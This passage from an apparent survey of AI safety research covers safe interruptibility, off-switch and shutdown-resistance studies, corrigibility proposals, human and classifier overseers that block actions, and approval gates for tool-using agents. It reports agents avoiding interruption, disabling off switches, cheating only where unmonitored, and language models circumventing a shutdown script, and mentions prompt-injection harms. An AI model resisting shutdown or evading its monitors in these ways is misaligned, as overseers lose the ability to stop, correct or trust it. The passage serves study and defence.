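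The agent had to learn this caution from data. When the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, lowering $k$ did not make the agent ask for help more often. The networks had too little data to predict that asking for help reliably gives a small reward, and a worst-case planner can recognise a safe option only if it has enough evidence that the option is safe. With 10% of the digits, lowering $k$ increased requests for help even more than it did with all of them.

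The last experiment used a driving game in which the car earned a reward of 1 for each cell it moved forward and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the ordinary agents drove at full speed almost all the time, since they had never been penalized for hitting one there. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would bring the same penalty as one beside it, and the agents planned for that possibility.

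None of these agents receives any reward after training, so a car that slows down for a harmless object will keep doing so until someone retrains it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues let the practitioner set the degree of caution by choosing $k$ and $N$, and they acknowledge that deliberately manipulating the agent's uncertainty could make it excessively conservative. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly where its actions lead and is uncertain only about the rewards, so it could help a robot that doesn't know what it will find in the valley, but not if the robot is unsure whether it can climb back out.

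## Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist or seek interruption

Even a cautious agent can misjudge a danger, so a designer may want an overseer who can stop it. An off switch is easy to build, but an agent that is still learning may treat interruptions as part of its task and adapt to them, which is harder to prevent.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to illustrate how interruptions can change what an agent learns. The robot can stay indoors and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it earns 0. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. By the same process, an agent could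 learn to disable its off switch, or to provoke interruptions if they increased its reward.

Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's records does not reliably solve the problem. For example, if someone deletes every step that leads into a certain state, the agent learns that it cannot reach that state. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward to make up for whatever it lost through an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong instead change the agent's behaviour and leave its rewards and observations as they are.

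### Interruption as a change of policy

During an interruption, the agent follows a different policy for a while. In its records, it looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function $I(h_{<t})$, between 0 and 1, determines whether the current history calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the overseer has sent a signal, or when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff.
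- The cap $\theta_t$ is the highest probability with which the agent can be interrupted at step $t$.
- The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping all motion or backing away from the cliff.

Applied to an ordinary policy $\pi$, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy, the scheme produces an interruptible policy:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h_{<t}) = \theta_t I(h_{<t})\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h_{<t}) + \left(1 - \theta_t I(h_{<t})\right) \pi(a \mid h_{<t}).$$

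The cap is part of the agent and does not depend on how often the overseer presses the button. If $\theta_t = 0.9$ and $I = 1$ whenever the overseer presses, the agent ignores one press in ten.

Safe interruptibility requires that interruptions have no lasting effect on what the agent learns. A base policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible in a class of environments if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of caps $\theta_t$ rises to 1 and keeps $\pi$ strongly asymptotically optimal. Here, optimality is judged on the interrupted agent's history, but the value of $\pi$ and the best attainable value both assume no further interruptions. The agent must therefore eventually act as if it will never be interrupted again. A weak version requires this only on average over time.

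### A policy that avoids the place where it gets stopped

An agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In state $s_1$, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in $s_1$, while action $a$ gives 1 and moves it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ gives another 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take $b$, which gives 0.

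Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, and always taking $b$ in $s_1$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. If $\theta$ is at least 0.5, an agent that starts in $s_1$ and always tries to take $a$ gets at most

$$1 + 0.5 \times (1-\theta) + 0.25 \times 2 \leq 1.75,$$

where the last term generously assumes no interruptions after the second step.

| Policy | Value without interruptions | Value with $\theta \geq 0.5$ |
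|---|---|---|
| Always take $a$ | 2 | at most 1.75 |
| Take $b$ in $s_1$ | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The agent that accounts for interruptions therefore stays in $s_1$, where nobody interrupts it. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the uninterrupted optimum at every step, so it fails even the weak version of the definition. A safely interruptible agent keeps going to $s_2$, although it earns less there. This loss is deliberate, because it means the agent does not avoid interruption by its overseer.

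### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Whether a learning algorithm behaves like the first agent or the second depends on which future it uses in its estimates. Q-learning, the algorithm that Heger made pessimistic, updates its estimate after each step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one observation moves the estimate. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

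$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \right].$$

Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns the value of the behaviour it is following, including its mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy and can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one.

In the two-state example, Q-learning's estimates for $s_1$ converge to $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ for $a$ and $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ for $b$, however often the overseer intervenes in $s_2$, so its base policy takes $a$. Sarsa's estimates include the forced action. As $\theta$ approaches 1, its estimate for $a$ is at most $1 + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.5 \times 2) = 1.5$, while staying with $b$ is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid $s_2$.

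Safe Sarsa fixes the problem by changing one line of Sarsa. When it updates $Q(s,a)$, it draws $a'$ from its own base policy at $s'$, even if the overseer has forced it to take a different action there. Its estimates then converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

The proof relies on the fact that an interruption changes which action the agent takes but not what the action does. If the overseer makes the robot brake, the robot still observes what braking does. Interruptions therefore affect how often Q-learning updates each estimate, but not the value that estimate converges to. The usual convergence theorem applies as long as the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed and the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state. The base policy must also explore less and less, so that in the limit it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

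### Why the button must sometimes fail

The cap exists because the agent must try every action. If the overseer always interrupted in some state and the agent always obeyed, the agent would never learn what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, but fewer over time.

Suppose the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. On the $n$th visit to a state, they set

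$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions, the chance that the agent tries a particular one at random without being interrupted is at least

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\varepsilon\,(1-\theta) = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}.$$

This chance falls towards zero, but the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the agent still takes every action infinitely often. If $\theta$ rose faster, as $1 - c'/n$, the chance would fall like $n^{-3/2}$. The sum would then be finite, and the agent might stop trying some action for good.

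Under this scheme, the agent explores slowly and ignores many interruptions. With two actions, $c = c' = 1$ and an overseer who presses the button on every visit, the agent explores a given action about seven times in a million visits and ignores about 2,000 presses.

### Interruption and irreversible harm

Orseau and Armstrong assume a finite, communicating MDP in these proofs. It has no traps, so ignored presses of the interruption button do limited damage. They mention stopping a robot whose misbehaviour "may lead to irreversible consequences" as a use for interruptions, but their convergence theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa do not cover that case.

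Suppose an agent at a cliff edge can step back or jump, and the overseer presses the button on every visit to make it step back. Even if the agent already rates stepping back higher, with $c = c' = 1$ it jumps with probability $1/(2n)$ on its $n$th visit, so its chance of surviving a hundred visits is about 6%. Setting $c' = 0.01$ raises the chance of surviving a million visits to about 93%, but the chance still goes to zero as the number of visits grows. The requirement that makes learning succeed is a version of the Try Everything Lemma, and it likewise means that an agent that keeps returning to the edge eventually jumps.

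A designer can instead set $\theta = 1$ at the edge, so that the button always works. The agent then never jumps, but it never learns that jumping is bad either. Its estimate for jumping stays wherever it started. If that value is high, Q-learning's maximum carries it back to the states leading up to the edge, and the agent may keep walking there only for the overseer to stop it each time. It would jump on the first day the overseer was away. (An overseer who vetoes single actions can run into the same problem.)

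In terms of the destruction theorem, a reliable button can keep the agent alive by giving up optimality in what the agent actually does, since the interruption policy need not be optimal. But safe interruptibility concerns the base policy, which is still supposed to become optimal, and the agent cannot learn the true value of a fatal action without taking it or being told.

### A safely interruptible agent for deterministic computable environments

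Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for a far more capable learner than Q-learning. AIXI was unsuitable because it is not asymptotically optimal, so they adapted an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed for all deterministic computable environments. The agent keeps a list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its observations. It occasionally explores by acting at random for about $\log t$ steps.

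In the original design, an exploration phase starts at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. Orseau and Armstrong raise this to roughly $1/(2\sqrt{t})$, so that enough phases escape interruption, and set $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. They prove that the agent is weakly safely interruptible. In outline:

1. Each time an observation contradicts the agent's current model, it moves further down the list. It never passes the true environment, so it eventually settles on some model $\bar\mu$.
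2. Exploration takes up a vanishing share of the steps, so the agent's base policy is nearly always the best policy for $\bar\mu$.
3. Suppose that this policy kept falling short of the true optimum by more than some fixed amount, on a fixed fraction of steps. At each of those steps, either the best policy for $\bar\mu$ or the truly optimal one would produce an observation that contradicts $\bar\mu$ within a fixed number of steps $\tau$.
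4. A random exploration phase can follow the right policy for $\tau$ steps by luck, without an interruption. At step $k$ the chance of this is roughly proportional to $\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{\tau}}$. These chances add up to infinity, so it happens sooner or later and the agent discards $\bar\mu$, which contradicts the first step.

This class includes some environments with traps, but the theorem, like other guarantees of asymptotic optimality, does not protect the agent from them. The agent also becomes obedient very slowly. At the millionth step, it still ignores about 7% of presses, and this share falls to 1% only at about step $10^{43}$. With the original exploration rate, the cap would have to be $1 - 1/\log\log t$, and the agent would ignore about 38% of presses at the millionth step.

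Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the cap could rise faster, and whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible. They also pointed out that scheduled interruptions may need a different solution. For example, a robot that is shut down at two o'clock every night should not resist the shutdown, but it should first put down what it is carrying.

### Off switches and whisky

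*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of this problem. An agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. An interrupted episode returns about −100, so an agent that maximises reward makes a detour to press the button.

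Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms each trained for a million steps. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicts, but this required a small change to the program. When the interruption replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up", Rainbow had to record "up" as its action. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left sometimes leaves it stuck, and so would have treated the interruption as part of its environment.

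The same indifference is harmful in another of their environments, where the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes nine-tenths of the agent's later moves exploratory. Rainbow drank it because it estimated the value of walking straight to the gold afterwards, without accounting for those exploratory moves. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the flask.

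Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to any process that changes an agent's actions, including a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. They found that whether an agent ignores interruptions depends on whether its update uses the action it would have chosen or the one it was made to take, not on whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Their "virtual Sarsa", which makes the same repair as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores interruptions. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually carried out. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

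In a third environment, the agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward function in either one. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes | chooses reality, cheats openly and gets caught |
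| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes | chooses reality, cheats openly and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no | chooses the simulation, where nobody checks, and cheats |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no | behaves well in the simulation and cheats in reality |

The evolution strategy earned the most reward and was the most dangerous. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that the overseer kept catching, since their failures reveal that the reward function is wrong. They also show that no algorithm in the table handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly, because each either accounts for changes to its actions or doesn't. A designer can sometimes get both right by deciding case by case which changes count as part of the environment. For the whisky, the agent would record the move it intended, and so learn that after drinking its actual moves differ from the intended ones.

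### Several learners

Agents can also learn from each other's interruptions. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate despite a small penalty, even though nobody has ever interrupted it. Adam can then no longer slow down, even when there is snow on the road.

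El Mhamdi and colleagues define "dynamic safe interruptibility" for several agents learning at once. The definition does not refer to an optimal policy, because each agent's best policy depends on the others. It has two conditions. First, the agents must still try every joint action infinitely often in every state, even as the cap on the probability of interruption rises to 1. Second, given the current estimates, state and action, the next update must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

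Q-learners that observe all agents' actions meet the second condition, but those that observe only their own may not. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if they match. If interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1, the first learns that 0 is worthless, although the second might have matched it if left alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling all the agents whenever any agent is interrupted and having them discard those steps. This is safe because the interruption is decided before the outcome, so discarding the steps does not select for particular outcomes.

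One of their two exploration schedules appears to be wrong. For a single agent it sets $\varepsilon = c/n$ and $\theta = 1 - c'/n$, so the chance of an uninterrupted exploratory action falls in proportion to $1/n^2$. These chances have a finite sum, so the agent may stop exploring. Their other schedule, which uses logarithms, avoids the problem.

### Agents that foresee the off switch

Orseau and Armstrong presented their universal agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, replied that their method only changes what an agent learns after an interruption. He said it does not cover an agent that wants some future outcome, understands that it must keep running to bring it about, and foresees being switched off even though no one has yet tried to do so. He added that if such an agent knew about the code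 that makes it interruptible, it would have no reason to keep that code.

The counterexample works because it treats the interruption as part of the agent. The universal agent plans using models of its environment, so its plans never account for being stopped. A planner that learns about the physical world could discover that a certain signal stops its motors. The off switch would then be part of the environment it models, like the cliff. Hudson (2025) similarly points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a state space that includes neither the agent nor its shutdown signals. Temporarily forcing an action also differs from shutting the agent down permanently, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that Orseau and Armstrong's model has no shutdown state.

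Resistance to shutdown arises quite easily in models that include it. Theorists often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that optimal agents tend to avoid such a state under most reward functions because entering it closes off every other option.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a more general result that Elliott Thornley proved. It applies to an agent that has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from the future, and does not mind tampering with its shutdown button as such. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause one if it prefers what follows a press. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

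Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it shows much about catastrophes. In Thornley's model, nobody asks the agent to shut down. A request would be evidence that carrying on could be very bad, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes might then prefer to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This reply depends on the agent already caring about what people want. The warehouse robot doesn't, because its reward counts only boxes, and people are most likely to need the off switch when an agent has learned the wrong goal.

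Experiments with language models show that resistance can occur without any history of interruptions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to comply. Unclear or conflicting instructions may therefore cause much of the resistance. The task was also harmless, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would do if more were at stake.

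These tests also leave out much of what worried Yudkowsky. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for adding a shutdown request to existing test tasks, measures whether an agent complies once the request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant.

### Goals that accept shutdown

Several recent proposals try to give a planning agent a goal under which it has no reason to interfere with its off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee a standard list of five desirable behaviours, including shutting down on request and not tampering with the button, across all the environments it considers. It proposes ranking several rewards instead, so that the agent compares its options on obedience and safety first and uses the task reward only to break ties.

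Hudson keeps the original reward but changes what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose an agent can go straight to its target or first take a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown signals. Going straight there is worth 10 if the agent refuses any shutdown, but 5 if it accepts shutdown, because it may be shut down before it arrives. The detour is worth 8. An ordinary agent goes straight there and refuses shutdown, or takes the detour if it cannot refuse.

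In Hudson's scheme, the agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action. The reward is the value the action would have had if the agent had refused all shutdown requests, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them. Taking the direct route and accepting shutdown earns $10 + \delta$, while the detour earns at most $8 + \delta$, so the agent takes the direct route and lets people shut it down. Since later events cannot change a reward it has already received, it has no reason to protect its future.

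Hudson proves that the transformed goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a shutdown. In gridworld experiments based on the off-switch test, agents trained on this goal behaved as intended most of the time, while agents given standard training almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models by describing the goal in their instructions. The models had to pass impossible coding tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they had the information needed to disable the monitor, models told simply to pass the tests did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% for those given the transformed goal. Both groups still planned to cheat in about nine cases out of ten, so a model that accepts shutdown can still have a bad plan. Describing a goal in instructions is also a weaker test than training a model on it.

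The method also has the problem that motivates Orseau and Armstrong's cap. To estimate what would happen if it refused a shutdown, an agent has to learn from cases in which the shutdown did not take effect. Hudson suggests that even an agent that accepts shutdown should sometimes be left running during training. If the shutdown was meant to prevent an irreversible accident, leaving the agent running could cause that accident.

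Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to make agents indifferent to how long they run by training them to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths, so it gains nothing by delaying shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way by reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose the same length. In their tests, language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, and the training roughly halved the average probability of doing so. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

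Thorstad objects that this indifference can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one, and nobody minds which it chooses. An agent trained to be neutral picks each length half the time and collects 5.5 coins on average. It still scores perfectly on the measures used in training, because they compare it only with the best policy for each length. The loss grows with the value of the longer run.

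### Stops from outside, and what happens afterwards

None of these methods yet guarantees that a capable planner will allow itself to be stopped. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that regulators should rely on permissions and controls that work without the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to build override mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop". Its definition of interruptibility also includes being able to reverse what the agent has done, but an off switch cannot undo a mistake the agent has already made. Hudson likewise acknowledges that an agent that accepts every correction may do great damage before anyone asks it to stop, and suggests adding a reason for caution, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimism.

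Even if an overseer stops the agent in time, the agent may be unsafe when it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies rely on a memory of recent observations. This memory keeps updating during an override, so it fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose. After the drone regained control, it was more likely to collide, and its altered decisions could lead it into more unfamiliar situations, prolonging the problem. Designs that gave the policy information about the interruption did better, and the best of them reduced collisions after an override by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems concern the policy an agent learns in the limit, so they do not rule out a crash soon after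 the overseer returns control.

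## Blocking dangerous actions and requiring approval

An off switch suspends the agent's whole policy for a while. An overseer can instead block only the individual actions that look dangerous, while the agent keeps acting and learning. The overseer has to know which actions to stop, but not how to do the task well.

### A filter for any learner

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, put a program between the agent and its environment. The program relays the agent's actions and the environment's states and rewards, and a person can have it change any of them. Because the program doesn't use any information about the agent's internal workings, it works with any learning algorithm, but the agent cannot ask the person informative questions and the person cannot fit the advice to what the agent already knows.

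To block dangerous actions, the program does the following:

1. The agent, in state $s$, proposes an action $a$.
2. If the overseer accepts $a$, the program sends it to the environment.
3. If the overseer rejects $a$, the program sends nothing. It tells the agent that it is still in $s$ and gives it a large penalty.
4. The program stores the rejected pair $(s,a)$ so that it can block the same mistake by itself, and the agent chooses again.

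In a small grid world, for example, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and entering a lava pit gives −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, a person blocks the move. The agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or less, with no sign that anyone intervened. The penalty teaches the agent that the action is bad, whereas an agent that a perfectly reliable off switch always stops at a cliff edge never learns that jumping is bad. If the number of states is finite, the person can leave once the agent has tried each dangerous action once.

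Blocking does not change which policy is best, as long as the overseer never blocks an action that this policy uses. Abel and colleagues show that an overseer with only rough knowledge can meet this condition. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and suppose that the overseer's estimate $Q_H(s,a)$ is never off by more than $\beta$. The overseer allows an action only if

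$$Q_H(s,a) \geq \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta.$$

The best action always passes. Its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's is at most $\beta$ too high, so its estimate is at most $2\beta$ below the highest. An action that is more than $4\beta$ worse than the best never passes.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the ridge in the earlier example is worth 5 and descending into the valley is worth 2.8. An overseer whose estimates are within $\beta = 0.5$ of the true values is certain to block the descent, because the difference of 2.2 is more than $4\beta = 2$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the overseer might rate the two actions 4.4 and 3.4. That gap of 1 is less than $2\beta = 1.2$, so the overseer would let the robot descend.

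Abel and colleagues also state that the agent's overall value never falls more than $4\beta$ below the best. Their proof shows this only for one poor action followed by optimal behaviour. An agent that takes an action $4\beta$ worse than the best at every step can lose $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, or $40\beta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. This matters for traps because a robot might reach the valley by a long series of gentle descents, none of which lowers the value enough for the overseer to block it.

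They tested the scheme on Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, and counted moving the paddle above a speed limit as a catastrophe. A program acted as the overseer. After 400,000 actions, an agent without the block had nearly learned to keep to the limit, but its total reward over those actions was about five times worse than that of an agent with the block.

### Replacing the human with a classifier

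An agent that sees the world through a camera almost never meets the same state twice, so a list of forbidden state-action pairs is of little use and the overseer's judgement has to generalise to new states. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network to imitate a human overseer and tested it with deep reinforcement learning on three Atari games.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the experiments treated one outcome in each game as catastrophic. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned from the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. It was tuned to miss as few dangerous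 actions as possible, even if it blocked some safe ones.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the human, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | more than 10,000 | none |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own barriers | more than 10,000 | none |
| Road Runner | the agent loses a life on Level 1 | more than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

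The agents still learned to play well. But an overseer could prevent each of these catastrophes at the last moment, even with no skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues deliberately left out outcomes such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

Other agents received the penalties but were no longer blocked after the human left. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it had no recent experience of the penalty, and further training overwrote what it had learned. The probability that a skilled agent would choose the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped attempting the move when learning and random choice were both switched off. An agent that continues to learn therefore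 needs a permanent block, however large the penalty.

Saunders and colleagues call their Road Runner experiment an instructive failure. The player in this game runs from a coyote, and an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating Level 1 than by going on to Level 2. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and let the coyote kill it there. The Blocker did not classify this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

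The other obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. The ratio was this low only because a fresh agent blunders constantly. An agent that had already learned to avoid the danger would attempt it about once in 100,000 observations, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days to collect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach every ledge it could fall from, and watching them would take a person at least a year.

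Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the human's workload, such as using agents that seek out catastrophes early and calling the human only when the agent nears an unfamiliar region. Researchers training robots are still trying to reduce it. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control, while a person remains as a backup.

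### Why some learners adapt to the overseer

The Road Runner agent adapted to its overseer, but the experiments with off switches showed that whether a learner does this depends partly on its algorithm. Langlois and Everitt explain the difference with what they call a modified-action MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one extra function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. This function, which a veto changes, gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$.

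Several definitions of the best policy give the same answer in an ordinary MDP but different answers once someone modifies the agent's actions. Q-learning's update uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent then does, so $P_A$ has no effect on the values it settles on. Empirical Sarsa's update uses the action the agent carries out in the next state, so its values depend on $P_A$, but only for future steps. An evolution strategy compares whole policies by the reward they earned, so anything that affects the reward affects which policy it chooses.

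The rewards in the task described earlier, where a supervisor aborts the real task if the agent's policy cheats in a simulation, show how this works. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, cheating earns 3 and 1, and an abort earns −3. Ignoring discounting, the algorithms reason as follows:

- Q-learning values reality at 3, because it assumes that its best action there will go through. It chooses reality, tries to cheat and receives −3.
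- Empirical Sarsa values reality at −3, because an abort is what follows in practice. It settles for cheating in the simulation, worth 1. If it found itself in reality it would still try to cheat, since it compares 3 with 2 for the current action as though nobody would step in.
- The evolution strategy finds the policy that is honest in the simulation and cheats in reality, and earns 3.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can evade an overseer. It can steer towards states where the overseer intervenes less, or it can change its policy so that the overseer sees no reason to intervene. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first, the evolution strategy has an incentive to do both, and Q-learning has no incentive to do either.

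They suggest that choosing the right learner could prevent failures like the one in Road Runner. But the schemes of Abel and Saunders and their colleagues also change the reward. An agent penalized for each blocked proposal learns about the block whatever its algorithm, and if a dangerous action brings a high reward, the agent gains from any version of it that the overseer misses. Without the penalty, a Q-learner has no incentive to look for gaps in the overseer's blocking, but it may keep proposing the dangerous action forever, and it can still find a gap by chance.

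Ignoring the overseer also reduces an agent's reward, as it did in this example. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same model causally, notes that disregarding how others may override its decisions is generally suboptimal for an agent. Training methods that select only for reward will therefore tend to produce agents that take the overseer into account.

### Approval for agents that use tools

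Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as delete a file or issue a refund. A separate program, called a gate, can check each call before it runs and allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Few users would approve every call by hand, so the gate needs a rule for which calls require approval.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) base the rule on whether a mistake can be reversed. They sorted 536 tools into five classes.

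| Class | What recovery would take | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | nothing, since the call changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | restoring a recorded earlier state that no outsider has acted on | 31 |
| R2 | a further action that makes up for the change at a known cost | 18 |
| R3 | another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure | 115 |

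Their gate asks the user about calls labeled R2 or above, and treats an unknown tool as R4. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched, and 67 were higher.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted where the gate would have paused, though a replay cannot show how users would have answered. They identified 29 harmful actions that the model took because of instructions planted by an attacker. A rule based only on reading and writing would have paused before 18 of them. The gate would have paused before all 29, because once the agent has read any data, it also asks about calls that could send data out. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a web request as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Of the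 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question.

The classes also depend on how well the undo works. In tests where someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy always erased that person's edits too.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that searches a hand-written catalogue for calls that would reverse the proposed one. The program scores the reversing sequence by its weakest step and refuses the proposed call if the score is below 0.80. In simulated customer service, the average task reward rose in 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of business. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, while a stronger one lost 0.24 on retail tasks. The reward does not measure how much harm was prevented by refusing calls, but the losses suggest the same drawback as requiring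 a way back, since a customer may want an irreversible action.

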